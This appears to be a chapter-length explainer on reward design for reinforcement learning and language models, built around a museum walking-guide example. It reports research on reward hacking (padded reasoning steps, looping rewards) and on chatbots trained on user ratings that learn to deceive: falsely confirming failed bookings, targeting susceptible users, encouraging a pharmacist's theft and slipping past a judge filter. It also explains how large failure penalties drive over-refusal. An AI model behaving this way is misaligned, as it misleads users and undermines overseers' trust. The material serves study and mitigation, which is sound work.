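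The team can still work out how many of A's silent visitors must have arrived for A to be the better route. B is better if fewer than 56% arrived, and A is better if more than 67% did, whatever happened on B's silent trips. Even a small audit is therefore worthwhile. If the team traced only 20 randomly chosen silent visitors from route A and found that five had arrived, it could be fairly confident in recommending B. If the true share were 56%, only about one such audit in 200 would find five or fewer arrivals.

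## Scoring progress, arrival and giving up

Even if the guide's team knows how every trip ended, it still has to decide how to score a trip with many steps. If only arrival earns points, a system has nothing to learn from until it first arrives by chance. Developers therefore often add smaller rewards for progress, but these can teach the system to keep making progress without ever arriving.

### Rewards for progress

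Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The program drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, according to their account, which Klassen (2016) quotes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. It earned points on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost none on the rest.

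Rewarding progress can make moving back and forth score more than reaching the goal. For example, a bicycle on a straight road might lose 1 point for every step, gain 3 for a step towards the goal, gain nothing extra for a step away, and gain 100 for arriving. From four steps away, riding straight to the goal scores 4 × (3 − 1) + 100 = 108. Riding one step forward and one step back scores 2 − 1 = 1, so 216 steps of this also score 108, and the total keeps growing if nothing stops the bicycle.

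The bicycle can also collect both rewards. If an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, the highest-scoring plan is to pace back and forth for 996 of them and then ride to the goal, which earns 498 + 108 = 606 points. A bigger reward for arriving wouldn't prevent this, because the bicycle would still pace first and collect the reward at the end.

Many systems give later rewards less weight, multiplying them by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, pacing forever is worth about 51 points and riding straight about 105, so pacing no longer scores higher. With γ = 0.999, pacing is worth about 501 points and riding straight about 108. Whether the system learns to pace can therefore depend on a setting that the team chose for other reasons.

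### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to reward progress without creating such loops. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might estimate how close the state is to the goal. Each move from s to a next state s′ then earns an extra reward:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

On the straight road, let γ be 1 and let the potential be −3 times the number of steps left. A step towards the goal still earns 3, but a step away now loses 3. Pacing forward and back scores (3 − 1) + (−3 − 1) = −2, which is the original penalty for two steps. The gains and losses in potential also cancel on any larger loop, because a bicycle that returns to a state returns to the same potential. Riding straight still earns 108, of which 96 comes from the original reward and 12 from the difference in potential between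 start and goal. Every other path from the start to the goal gets the same 12.

The general proof is short. Let Q(s, a) be the best total the system can expect if it takes action a in state s. By the Bellman equation, this equals the expected reward for the action plus the best total from the next state:

Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

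Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max(Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the Bellman equation for the reward R + F, so the new totals are the old ones minus Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, the best action stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

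The potential doesn't have to be accurate. According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the guarantee holds for any potential, even one that changes during training. A poor estimate can make learning slower, but it can't make a bad policy optimal. Developers can therefore let a language model write the estimate, as *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) does by asking it for a measure of progress on each subtask. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that Text2Reward and Eureka have language models write rewards of a more general form. The guarantee doesn't cover those rewards, so a bad output can change which policy is optimal.

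Shaping does not correct mistakes in the original reward. If the guide earns 100 points whenever a phone comes within fifty metres of the museum, a good potential will only help it learn sooner to send people to the locked side gate.

The guarantee also requires a potential of zero in every state where an episode can end. Suppose the potential starts at 0 and rises by 3 with each step towards the museum. A visitor who gives up after three steps has gained 9 points from the rise in potential and lost 3 points in step penalties. If the calculation stops there, the failed trip scores +6. If the potential drops to zero at the end, the last move subtracts those 9 points and the trip scores −3, as it would have without shaping.

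*Tev* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, deliberately leaves this credit in place. Its potential reaches 1 only when the finished task passes its final check, but a failed attempt keeps the points for the progress it made. This is useful because many training methods compare whole attempts at the same task, and there is nothing to learn from if every attempt fails with the same score.

In *Tev*, any attempt that passes outscores any that fails, but a policy that never passes can still average more than one that sometimes does. For example, a policy that always stops 60% of the way averages 0.6, while one that passes half the time and otherwise gets nowhere averages 0.5. Partial credit of this kind makes sense when an unfinished task has some value to the user, but getting 60% of the way to the museum usually has none.

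### Padding and repeated corrections

Language models can also collect reward without making progress. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained small models on mathematics problems with 5 points for a correct answer. A second model scored each reasoning step for correctness, adding up to 1 point per step. The trained model learned to keep writing steps after it had finished solving the problem. In one example, five sensible steps score between 0.93 and 0.98. The steps after them consist of an emoji or a single word such as "ready" or "nothing", and score between 0.12 and 0.20. At 0.13 each, 39 such steps are worth more than a correct answer. This solution scored 146.42 in total.

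| Reward during training | Accuracy on the MATH test |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% |
| Correct answer plus step scores | 11.2% |
| Correct answer plus differences between step scores | 30.7% |
| The same, with step scores capped first | 31.4% |

The 11.2% comes from the first of five passes through the training data, and accuracy fell further in later passes. Using the differences between neighbouring steps' scores works for the same reason as potential-based shaping. Over a whole solution the differences cancel, leaving only the first step's score, however many steps follow. In this test, the method recovered the lost accuracy but improved very little on rewarding the correct answer alone.

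Penalising length was less reliable. Gao and colleagues found that with a fixed penalty per step, a solution padded with repetition could still outscore the correct one. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) subtracts 0.3 points when a judging model flags circular reasoning in an answer that misses the exact result. This penalty depends on the judge detecting the circularity, whereas score differences cancel without any detection.

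Scoring steps can also push a model to write fewer of them. In *Stop Summation* (2025), each answer was scored against an average, and one way of calculating that average put answers with more steps at a disadvantage. The model eventually wrote its whole answer as one very long step, so its reasoning could no longer be checked step by step.

A reward that looks careful can easily contain a small loop. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to inspect its own images and correct them in up to three rounds. The reward starts with a score for the final image, adds 0.3 times every improvement and subtracts 0.5 times every deterioration. To encourage correction over several rounds, it adds another 0.3 times the sum of all improvements except the largest.

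If one edit improves the image by x, the model earns 0.3x for progress. If it makes the improvement, undoes it and makes it again, it earns 0.6x + 0.3x − 0.5x = 0.4x for the same final image. The three-round limit keeps this gain small, and the loophole doesn't seem to have done much harm. After training, the model repaired 65% of the images that were wrong at first, up from 21%.

### The score for an ending

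If each step loses 1 point and every ending scores 0, a 12-step trip that arrives scores −12, while a trip that stops after one step scores −1. The guide can't give up on a visitor's behalf, but it can raise its score by suggesting routes that people abandon at the first corner. For arrival to score higher, giving up must carry a penalty of more than 11 points, on top of the points lost for steps already taken.

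A fixed penalty discourages giving up only on trips up to a certain length. With a penalty of 20, giving up after one step brings a total penalty of 21. That is worse than a 12-step walk but better than a 30-step one, so the system would still abandon its longest requests. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) points out the same incentive in robot training, where a time penalty encourages the robot to fail quickly if failure ends the episode. This penalty may not save time, either. In the paper's maze test, the robot averaged 112 steps without a time penalty and between 111 and 119 with one.

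A system can also learn to give up when continuing would bring more reward. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) describes a small teaching example in which a program can end an episode in a pit four steps away or at a goal eight steps away. The pit is the better choice only if its reward is more than 7.774. With that reward set to 5, the program still ended up in the pit in all ten runs. Because the pit was nearer and ended the episode, the program rarely got far enough to learn what the goal was worth. It needed more experience of the goal, so raising the penalty for failure would address the wrong problem. In an environment this small, one can tell whether the rewards or a lack of experience is at fault by calculating the best policy and comparing it with what the program does.

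If each step earns points, the system gains by delaying arrival, as does any system rewarded for time spent in a product. A guide that earns a point for every minute in the app will choose a 14-minute walk over a 10-minute one, and a 40-minute tour of the old town over both. With a discount factor of 0.99 per minute, endless wandering is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points, so finishing is the better choice only if arrival earns more than 100.

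*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) compares repeated bonuses with a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone. An agent can't collect the one-time bonus repeatedly, but the bonus can still change which path scores best, for example by making a detour past a landmark worthwhile.

### Bias from endings in imitation learning

The same problem turned up in *imitation learning*, where a system learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of a hand-written reward. In one common method, a classifier estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert rather than the learner. The learner earns reward for steps with a high D.

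Developers have calculated this reward as either −log(1 − D), which is always positive, or log D, which is always negative. The software usually gives the end of an episode a value of 0 by default. A classifier that has learned nothing and always outputs D = 0.5 then gives about +0.69 per step under the first formula and −0.69 under the second. The learner therefore gains by continuing the episode under the first formula and by ending it under the second, whatever the expert did.

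Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) worked this out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* for a task with two steps to the goal. With the positive formula and a discount factor of 0.99, going back once and repeating the first step earns more than the expert's direct path unless the first step's reward is less than about 2% of the last step's. With a fully trained classifier, the first step's reward would be about 63% of the last step's.

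They tested the positive formula with an untrained classifier on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. The robot scored around 1,000 points, roughly a third of the expert's score, without any demonstrations. The bias happened to suit this task, which mostly required staying upright. On a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible, the same formula failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

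Their repair adds a state after the end of the episode, where the system notionally stays forever, and lets the classifier judge that state like any other. The value of ending is then the reward for the last step plus

γr + γ²r + γ³r + … = γr / (1 − γ)

where r is the learned reward for the state after the end. With γ = 0.99 this is 99r, so an ending that the expert also reached can be worth a great deal. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations.

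Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, object that the repair treats all endings alike. In one of their tests, a program faces four doors. Opening any of them ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. They compared the two older formulas and the repair with log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative:

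| Success rate | Four doors | Red door, then blue | Room with lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always negative | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Learned value after the end | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Positive or negative | 97% | 91% | 97% |

The 26% is about what a program would get by opening one of the four doors at random. This fits the objection, because if all the doors lead to the same state after the end, and most of the value lies in that state, the choice of door hardly matters.

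The evidence for Jena and colleagues' own formula is less clear. Kostrikov and colleagues had warned that it tends to be negative early in training, when the classifier easily recognises the learner, which encourages the learner to stop early. Jena and colleagues' argument for the formula assumes a perfect classifier, which leaves out that early phase. Their tests used small grid worlds with three training runs each, and the always-negative formula also did well on the four doors. Their objection still seems sound, and it applies directly to the guide. Arriving, giving up and an app crash should be separate endings with separate values.

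The bias can also depend on how a method is implemented. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two small tests for this bias. Each step earns 1 in the first test, so the best policy is to continue, and −1 in the second, so the best policy is to stop. Two implementations of the same imitation method matched the expert on the first test but did worse than random choices on the second. A third implementation failed the first test and succeeded on the second. The tests run quickly, so a team can try them on its own training code before using real data.

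### People who give up and recordings that stop

An episode in the log can also stop although nothing has ended for the user. *Gymnasium* (2024), a widely used interface for training environments, separates *termination*, where the task is over and no more reward can follow, from *truncation*, where only the recording is over. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, give the rule for each case. For the last recorded step, the learner should use

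r, if the task ended
r + γv(s′), if only the recording stopped

where r is the reward for that step and v(s′) is the estimated value of going on from the state the system had reached.

Suppose the guide is penalised 30 minutes when a walker gives up, on top of the time already walked. Eight minutes into a route, 90% of the people still walking will arrive and 10% will give up, and both groups walk another 5 minutes on average. The expected walking time and penalty still to come add up to 5 + 0.1 × 30 = 8 minutes.

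| What happened after 8 minutes | Cost of the trip in minutes |
|---|---|
| The visitor arrived | 8 |
| The visitor gave up | 8 + 30 = 38 |
| The recording stopped while the visitor was walking | 8 + 8 = 16 |

If the code treated the stopped recording as an ordinary ending with a value of 0, the trip would look like a quick arrival. If it counted the trip as a failure to arrive, it would penalise the route for something that probably didn't happen.

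Pardo and colleagues show how much the mistake can matter. In a small grid with one goal worth 50 points and another worth 20, they cut every episode off after three steps. A learner that treated the cut-off as a real ending always headed for the nearest goal, while one that added the estimated value of continuing learned to head for the goal worth 50. In another test, a simulated one-legged robot trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

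Some time limits are part of the task. If the museum closes at five, a visitor who is still walking at five has not arrived, and the learner should not add an estimate of later rewards to the score. The policy then needs the remaining time as an input. Otherwise the learner will give a street corner one average value, even though a visitor there has a good chance of arriving in time in the morning and almost none at ten to five.

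The estimate for a stopped recording also assumes that the stop had nothing to do with how the trip was going. That is reasonable if the server closed all open records for maintenance, but not if someone closed the app because they were lost. In the guide's audit, only 25% of the silent trips on route A had ended at the museum, so giving them the 90% arrival rate of people still walking would make A look far too good. The team should use the audited rate for silent trips and keep the estimate for recordings it knows it cut off.

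### Setting the non-arrival penalty

*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) sets the penalty at what the user would lose. Suppose someone has an expensive ticket for a concert in another city and remembers it only on the day. A private jet would almost certainly get them there in time, but a cheap flight with a connection might not. If they miss the concert, they lose the price of the ticket, so that price is the penalty.

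Suppose the jet costs $10,000, the cheap flight $400 and the ticket $500, with a 30% chance of missing the connection. The cheap flight then costs 400 + 0.3 × 500 = $550 on average, including the risk of losing the ticket's value. The jet would be the better choice only if missing the concert cost more than $32,000.

The guide's visitors have no ticket price to go by, but the team can ask them to compare routes. Suppose a typical visitor thinks a 12-minute walk that fails one time in five is about as good as an 18-minute walk that never fails. If failed walks last as long as successful ones, then

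12 + 0.2 × D = 18

and the penalty D is 30 minutes. This comes on top of the walk. The 40 minutes that the team charged for a non-arrival in its first comparison of the routes included the wasted walk, so for someone who gives up after ten minutes the two figures agree. People with a timed ticket will lose more than people out for a stroll, and the app can ask about that when it takes the request.

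If the penalty for giving up is finite, giving up is sometimes right. In the model of Kolobov and colleagues, the system stops and takes the penalty D wherever the expected penalty for going on is at least as large. Suppose the best walking route would take a visitor 45 minutes on average, and having no route is as bad as losing 30 minutes. The guide should tell the visitor at the station that the walk isn't worthwhile, so they can take a taxi before losing any time on it.

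### When the penalty is too large

A team whose system quits too easily may want to set a very large penalty, D, for giving up. Kolobov and colleagues prove that each problem has a threshold for D above which only the chance of reaching the goal matters, and cost is used only to break ties. In their example, one action costs 1 and reaches the goal half the time, and another costs 3 and always reaches it. The two are equally good when D is 4, and the certain one is better when D is higher.

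For some tasks that is the right order of priorities. They mention climbing Mount Everest, where failure can mean death. For a museum visit it gives absurd advice. Suppose the guide could also send people along a main road that takes 45 minutes and gets 99.9% of them there. Route B takes 14 minutes and, according to the audit, gets 98% there. If failed walks again last as long as successful ones:

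| Penalty for a non-arrival | Route B | Main road | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 14.6 | 45.0 | B |
| 300 minutes | 20 | 45.3 | B |
| 2,000 minutes | 54 | 47 | Main road |

The main road scores better once the penalty exceeds about 1,630 minutes, or 27 hours. Every visitor would then walk an extra half hour to keep about one in fifty from missing the museum.

If the system is allowed to refuse, a large penalty for failure makes it refuse hard requests. If an arrival earns 20 points, a failed attempt loses D and a refusal scores 0, an attempt is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above D/(20 + D). That threshold is 60% for a penalty of 30 and 90% for a penalty of 180. Under the larger penalty, the guide would refuse to help a visitor who needs a step-free route even if it had an 80% chance of success.

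Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, call the extreme case the "inaction trap". When they trained agents with penalties for bad actions and no reward for completing the task, success fell to zero in every run, because doing nothing avoided every penalty. When they kept the reward for success, penalties reduced harmful actions on a benchmark of real command-line tasks from 3.7 to 0.7 per episode, while productive ones rose from about 4 to 13. The success rate was around 10% with or without the penalties, so the test provides little evidence about their effect on agents that usually succeed.

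Li and Shi advise penalising specific bad actions and never a mere lack of progress, since a system can avoid unproductive steps by taking none. A penalty for non-arrival doesn't create this problem as long as refusals also count as non-arrivals, because the system can't then escape the penalty by doing nothing. The penalty should be smaller for a refusal than for a failed walk, because a refusal lets the visitor make other plans straight away. If a refusal loses 10 points and a failed attempt loses 30, the guide should try whenever its chance of success is above 40%. Below that threshold, it has a reason to refuse openly. If every ending scored zero, it would instead learn to suggest a route that the visitor soon abandons.

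## Limiting reward gained by influencing users

So far the user's behaviour has served as an often incomplete measurement of the trip. A system that talks to its users or decides what they see can also change that measurement by influencing their behaviour.

The guide that overstates its walking times can learn to do so from its star ratings alone. Suppose that for a 14-minute walk to the museum, it sometimes said "about 14 minutes" and averaged 4.1 stars, and sometimes said "about 25 minutes" and averaged 4.4. The next update makes the second message more likely. Nobody wrote a rule about misleading visitors, and the guide doesn't represent what visitors expect. The update needs only some variation in the messages and a difference in their ratings. The ratings also exclude people who saw "25 minutes" and decided not to go, because only those who reach the museum give a rating.

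### Three paths from an action to the reward

Everitt and colleagues analyse such cases with causal diagrams, in which arrows run from a system's actions to the things they affect and finally to the reward. When the reward comes from users, the arrows can take three paths:

| Path | Example from the guide |
|---|---|
| Action → outcome → judgement → reward | A better route gets the visitor there sooner, and they rate it higher |
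| Action → judgement → reward | A false walking time makes the same walk seem quick |
| Action → later preferences → later judgements → later reward | The guide keeps sending a regular user down shopping streets until they like such walks, which are easy to supply |

The team wants the guide to earn reward only through the first path. They can't tell the three paths apart from the log, because each appears there as an action followed by a better rating. Collecting more ratings would only measure more precisely how much the false walking time improves them.

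Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call the third path "user tampering" and argue that it differs from tampering with a reward function. A recommender's reward function is usually fixed code that counts clicks or likes, and the user is part of the world the system acts on. Changing the user changes the behaviour being scored but leaves the scoring rule intact. This distinction rules out several remedies designed for reward function tampering.

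A system can also exploit these paths without retraining. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) had a language model rewrite its own tweets to increase engagement, with earlier tweets in its prompt. The tweets became more engaging but also more toxic, although the model's weights never changed. A team could create the same loop by pasting last week's ratings into the guide's prompt.

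### Recommenders that change their users

The early research on this problem was about recommender systems. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) pointed out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a system scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict, either by changing their interests or by driving away those whose clicks it predicts poorly.

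An obvious precaution is to train the system only on the immediate reward, so that it gains nothing from changing its future users. Krueger and colleagues tested whether this works with a very small game. At each step the learner either takes or invests (they call these "defect" and "cooperate"), and its reward also depends on what it did the step before:

| | Takes now | Invests now |
|---|---|---|
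| Took last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Invested last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Taking always earns half a point more than investing on the current step, but it lowers the reward on the next step by a full point. A learner that counts only the present reward should always take, and simple learners did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this addition, the learners often invested. Those that had invested earlier were scoring better at selection time, so their behaviour spread, even though each learner was still training on the present reward alone.

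Even with no selection and no weight on future rewards, Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, kept investing 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. A learner that usually invests has usually invested on the previous step too, so investing tends to coincide with the good scores that the earlier investment produced.

In a simulated news recommender, population-based training improved accuracy sooner but also made the readers' interests drift faster and further. Krueger and colleagues tried moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any later benefit from its actions would go to another learner. This nearly eliminated the problem in the small game but did not work well in the news simulation.

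The result matters for ordinary product teams because a company might train its recommender on immediate clicks and then, every month, keep the version with the best retention. That monthly choice also selects for long-term results, so it could favour versions that happen to change their users.

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender with an explicitly long horizon. It offered a reader 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a point per click. A "strong left" reader started with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two types. The simulation also included a simple form of polarisation, based on research on social media, in which articles from the opposing side made readers more likely to click on their own side's articles later.

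With left-leaning readers, the trained system used roughly the first quarter of the episode to infer their views. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked, and in the second half showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-leaning readers. It showed centrists, whose preferences it couldn't shift, what they already liked.

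Showing a right-wing article to the strong-left reader immediately loses 0.3 expected clicks. If 20 articles are still to come, the system gains clicks overall if this raises the chance of a click on each of them by more than 1.5 percentage points. A system that counted only the next click would never show the right-wing article.

The researchers found that a crude alternative, which recommended ten articles at random and then stuck with the most successful source, earned about as much reward. They take this as a sign that training can settle on a harmful policy even when a harmless one is nearly as good. However, the ten random articles would also have polarised the readers somewhat, which weakens the comparison.

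*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared recommenders with long and short horizons. In simulation, a recommender with a long horizon drove its users' preferences towards a single point, and one that considered only the present did the same to a lesser degree. A short horizon removes the incentive to shift people's preferences, but preferences may still shift because of what people happen to see.

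These results show what a learner does when it can change its users, but all three groups built that influence into their simulations, so the results don't measure how much real recommenders change people. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how often undesirable shifts occur in practice.

### Training a chatbot on simulated users

Chatbots shifted attention to the second path, in which the system's words directly influence the user's judgement. Williams, Carroll and colleagues ran the fullest experiment, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama 3, a safety-trained open model with 8 billion parameters, on ratings from simulated users.

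In each round, the chatbot answered many users, all played by a second language model that rated each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then updated the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes responses like the good examples more likely and responses like the bad ones less likely. KTO doesn't need two answers to the same prompt, so it suits the kind of feedback companies get from users. The updated chatbot then answered the next round of users.

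They used four settings, with about 128,000 different opening situations in all:

| Setting | The user's situation | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | An urge to do something harmful, such as gambling | Support for the urge | To encourage it and leave out the risks |
| Booking | A flight, hotel, table or event to book, with a tool that fails | News that the booking had worked | To claim success or talk the user out of booking |
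| Advice | Doubt about trying something harmful | Replies after the user had tried it and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
| Politics | A question that reveals the user's views | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The chatbot behaved properly at the start, apart from some flattery in the political setting and some poor advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and suggested monitoring the stock so that nobody would notice.

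The behaviour doesn't seem to depend on one model or training method. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, and a simpler method that trained only on the best conversations gave similar results, though more slowly.

The team also let a trained therapy chatbot write out its reasoning before it answered. It nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. The chatbot had written no such reasoning during training, so these justifications can't have caused the behaviour.

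### The booking assistant

The booking setting is the most instructive because it doesn't depend on users being gullible. In one example, a user wants three tickets to the musical *Hamilton*. The chatbot calls a booking tool, which returns a database error. The user can see only what the chatbot writes.

Simulated users tended to give low ratings when the chatbot mentioned errors, and during training it stopped mentioning them. Instead it said that the booking had gone through, asked for more details as though it had never tried to book, or raised doubts about the plan, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in that weather.

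The false confirmation earns a high rating because users rate the chatbot before they discover the deception. Suppose that users give an honest error message 4 out of 10 and a false confirmation 9. After discovering the deception at the theatre door, a user would give the false confirmation 1. But the conversation ends after two turns, so only the 9 enters the training data. Even a careful, sceptical user would give it a 9, since nothing on the screen contradicts the chatbot.

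The system's log contained the error. If the team had used the tool's record to decide whether a booking earned a reward, a false confirmation would have earned nothing. This is the easiest fix wherever a program can check the outcome, but advice about gambling has no such record.

### Singling out susceptible users

It is less plausible that every user in the therapy setting would reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues split the users into a susceptible group, who rated encouragement highly, and a larger group who preferred sound advice. The chatbot could read a short profile of each user. For the susceptible group, the profile mentioned traits such as relying heavily on the chatbot's opinion.

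When only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot still learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This behaviour earns the most reward, and it is hard to detect because an average over all conversations would look fine. On standard tests for flattery and toxicity, this chatbot scored the same as the original model.

Such a small group can matter because the training procedure used only the top 6.25% of conversations as positive examples. If the susceptible users' conversations all ranked that high, 2% of users would supply almost a third of the examples that the chatbot learned to imitate. Real feedback could have a similar effect, since the few people who leave ratings may differ a lot from those who don't.

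In another test, half the users were susceptible, but their profiles didn't mention gullibility and differed from the others' only in favourite colour, which was red instead of blue. The chatbot learned to target the red group even faster. When the opening situations were identical, it guessed from the conversation who was susceptible. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others, so removing personal profiles would not have been enough to prevent the targeting.

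### Safety training and model judges

The researchers tried two ways of preventing this. First, they mixed examples from public safety datasets into every round. Even when these made up to three-quarters of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They did improve the therapy chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a team relying on those tests would have thought the problem was getting better.

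In the second method, another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and removed harmful ones before training. Different versions used a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale for harm, or the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was best in every case.

In the therapy and political settings, the judge flagged most of the bad conversations, but the chatbot still learned some harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot then learned to talk people out of booking. The judge rarely flagged this, although it was given the tool's error message and an explicit instruction that hiding errors from the user was deception.

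A weather warning before a trip is sometimes good advice, and one conversation may not show whether the chatbot gave it for the user's benefit. Comparing many conversations makes this easier to judge. If the chatbot raises doubts in 5% of conversations where the booking works and 60% of those where it fails, the weather doesn't explain the difference.

### How far simulated users can be trusted

These experiments provide little evidence of how often such behaviour would occur in a real product. The booking tool failed every time. In the advice setting, the simulation gave users a good experience whenever they did the harmful thing, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic. Language models played the users and did most of the harm scoring. The researchers wanted to show that the behaviour can emerge, which requires only that a few real people would reward it.

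Later studies of real people make this assumption look reasonable. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people made financial or emotional decisions with an AI advisor. Some advisors had a hidden objective to promote a worse option, and they raised the odds of people preferring it roughly five- to eightfold. Between 76% and 87% of their users still called them helpful, so a thumbs-up button would have recorded most of these conversations as successes.

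Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had nearly 4,000 Americans talk with a chatbot that argued either for or against a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. People rated the chatbot that argued for the conspiracy as more informative and collaborative than the one that argued against it. A system trained on those ratings would have moved towards promoting conspiracies. However, telling the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting them.

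Neither study trained a chatbot on the ratings. Where companies have trained chatbots on real reactions, the documented results are milder than in the simulations. Meta's chatbot learned to be cheerful and to say goodbye too early, and OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users.

### Remedies and their costs

Developers can try to remove the reward for influencing users in at least four ways:

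| Remedy | Influence that stops paying | Influence that still pays | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only the immediate response | Slow changes to preferences | Flattery, and lies that work at once | No credit for help that pays off later |
| Collect the judgement after the outcome | Claims that the user can check by then | Harm that the user never notices | Delay and missing replies |
| Penalise estimated preference change | Steering away from a chosen baseline | Lies that leave preferences alone | Welcome changes count as harm |
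| Remove the reward along a chosen path | Whatever works through that path | Every other path | It needs a good model of the user |

**Short horizons.** A developer can set the discount factor γ to 0, so that only the reward for the present response counts. The political recommender then gains nothing by polarising its readers, because the benefit came entirely from later clicks. The incentive to flatter remains just as strong, because flattery raises the immediate reward. Williams and colleagues scored conversations of only one or two turns, which were enough to produce all the harmful behaviour they found. They saw no significant increase in harm with up to ten turns, but training was unstable at that length, so the result is weak evidence about what better methods would do.

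A short horizon also makes a system less useful. A coding assistant trained on the immediate response is not rewarded for asking a clarifying question before an edit, because the reward comes only once the edit is made.

**Later judgements.** The booking assistant's users would have rated it differently on the night of the show. Suppose the deceived users then give it 1 and those who heard about the error give it 6, because they had time to buy tickets elsewhere. Honesty now scores better. But many people won't answer a second request, and a team might be tempted to keep the first rating for everyone who doesn't. If a share q of users reply, the averages are

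false confirmation: 1q + 9(1 − q) = 9 − 8q
honest error: 6q + 4(1 − q) = 4 + 2q

If 20% of users reply, the false confirmation still scores higher than honesty, by 7.4 to 4.4. Honesty scores higher only if more than half reply. The team should therefore leave out the early ratings and correct for who replies, as with any other missing feedback.

Delaying user feedback helps only if users eventually find out that they could have been better advised. Someone who bought the second-best fitness tracker on an advisor's recommendation may still be content with it a year later because they never learned that a better one was available.

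**Penalties for changing preferences.** To penalise a recommender for changing users' preferences, a developer first has to estimate the change. Carroll and colleagues train a model on past logs of what the system offered and what each user chose, to infer what the user likes at each point. They then use the model to simulate how the same users' preferences would develop under a new recommender before it is deployed.

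They compare the result with a baseline of "safe" preferences. This could be what users liked at the start, or what they would have come to like if the recommendations had been random. The distance between the two is

D = Σ (value of each chosen item under the new preferences − its value under the safe ones)

Suppose a recommender gets a user to choose 100 articles, each worth 0.8 to them under their new preferences but only 0.5 under the safe ones. Engagement is 80 and D is 30. Subtracting D in full leaves 50, which is what the articles would have been worth under the preferences the user would otherwise have had. A second recommender that leaves preferences alone and offers 100 articles worth 0.6 each scores 60, so it now ranks above the first.

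In the team's simulation, the long-horizon recommender scored 35% worse on their measure than the short-horizon one, which scored 40% worse than a recommender trained with the penalty. The penalised recommender still produced engagement.

The penalty doesn't distinguish between manipulating users and introducing them to things they come to like. If someone discovers jazz through a recommender and loves it, their preferences have moved far from the baseline, and the penalty reduces the system's reward. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback for the sake of caution. The estimate of users' preferences also depends on an assumed link between what people like and what they choose, which is least reliable where people choose things they later regret.

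Everitt and colleagues look for designs in which tampering earns no reward, however capable the system becomes. Kasirzadeh and Evans show that most of these designs fail for recommenders, because they assume that the user's true preferences don't affect what the system observes next. A recommender needs to observe clicks to learn what to recommend, and clicks depend on those preferences.

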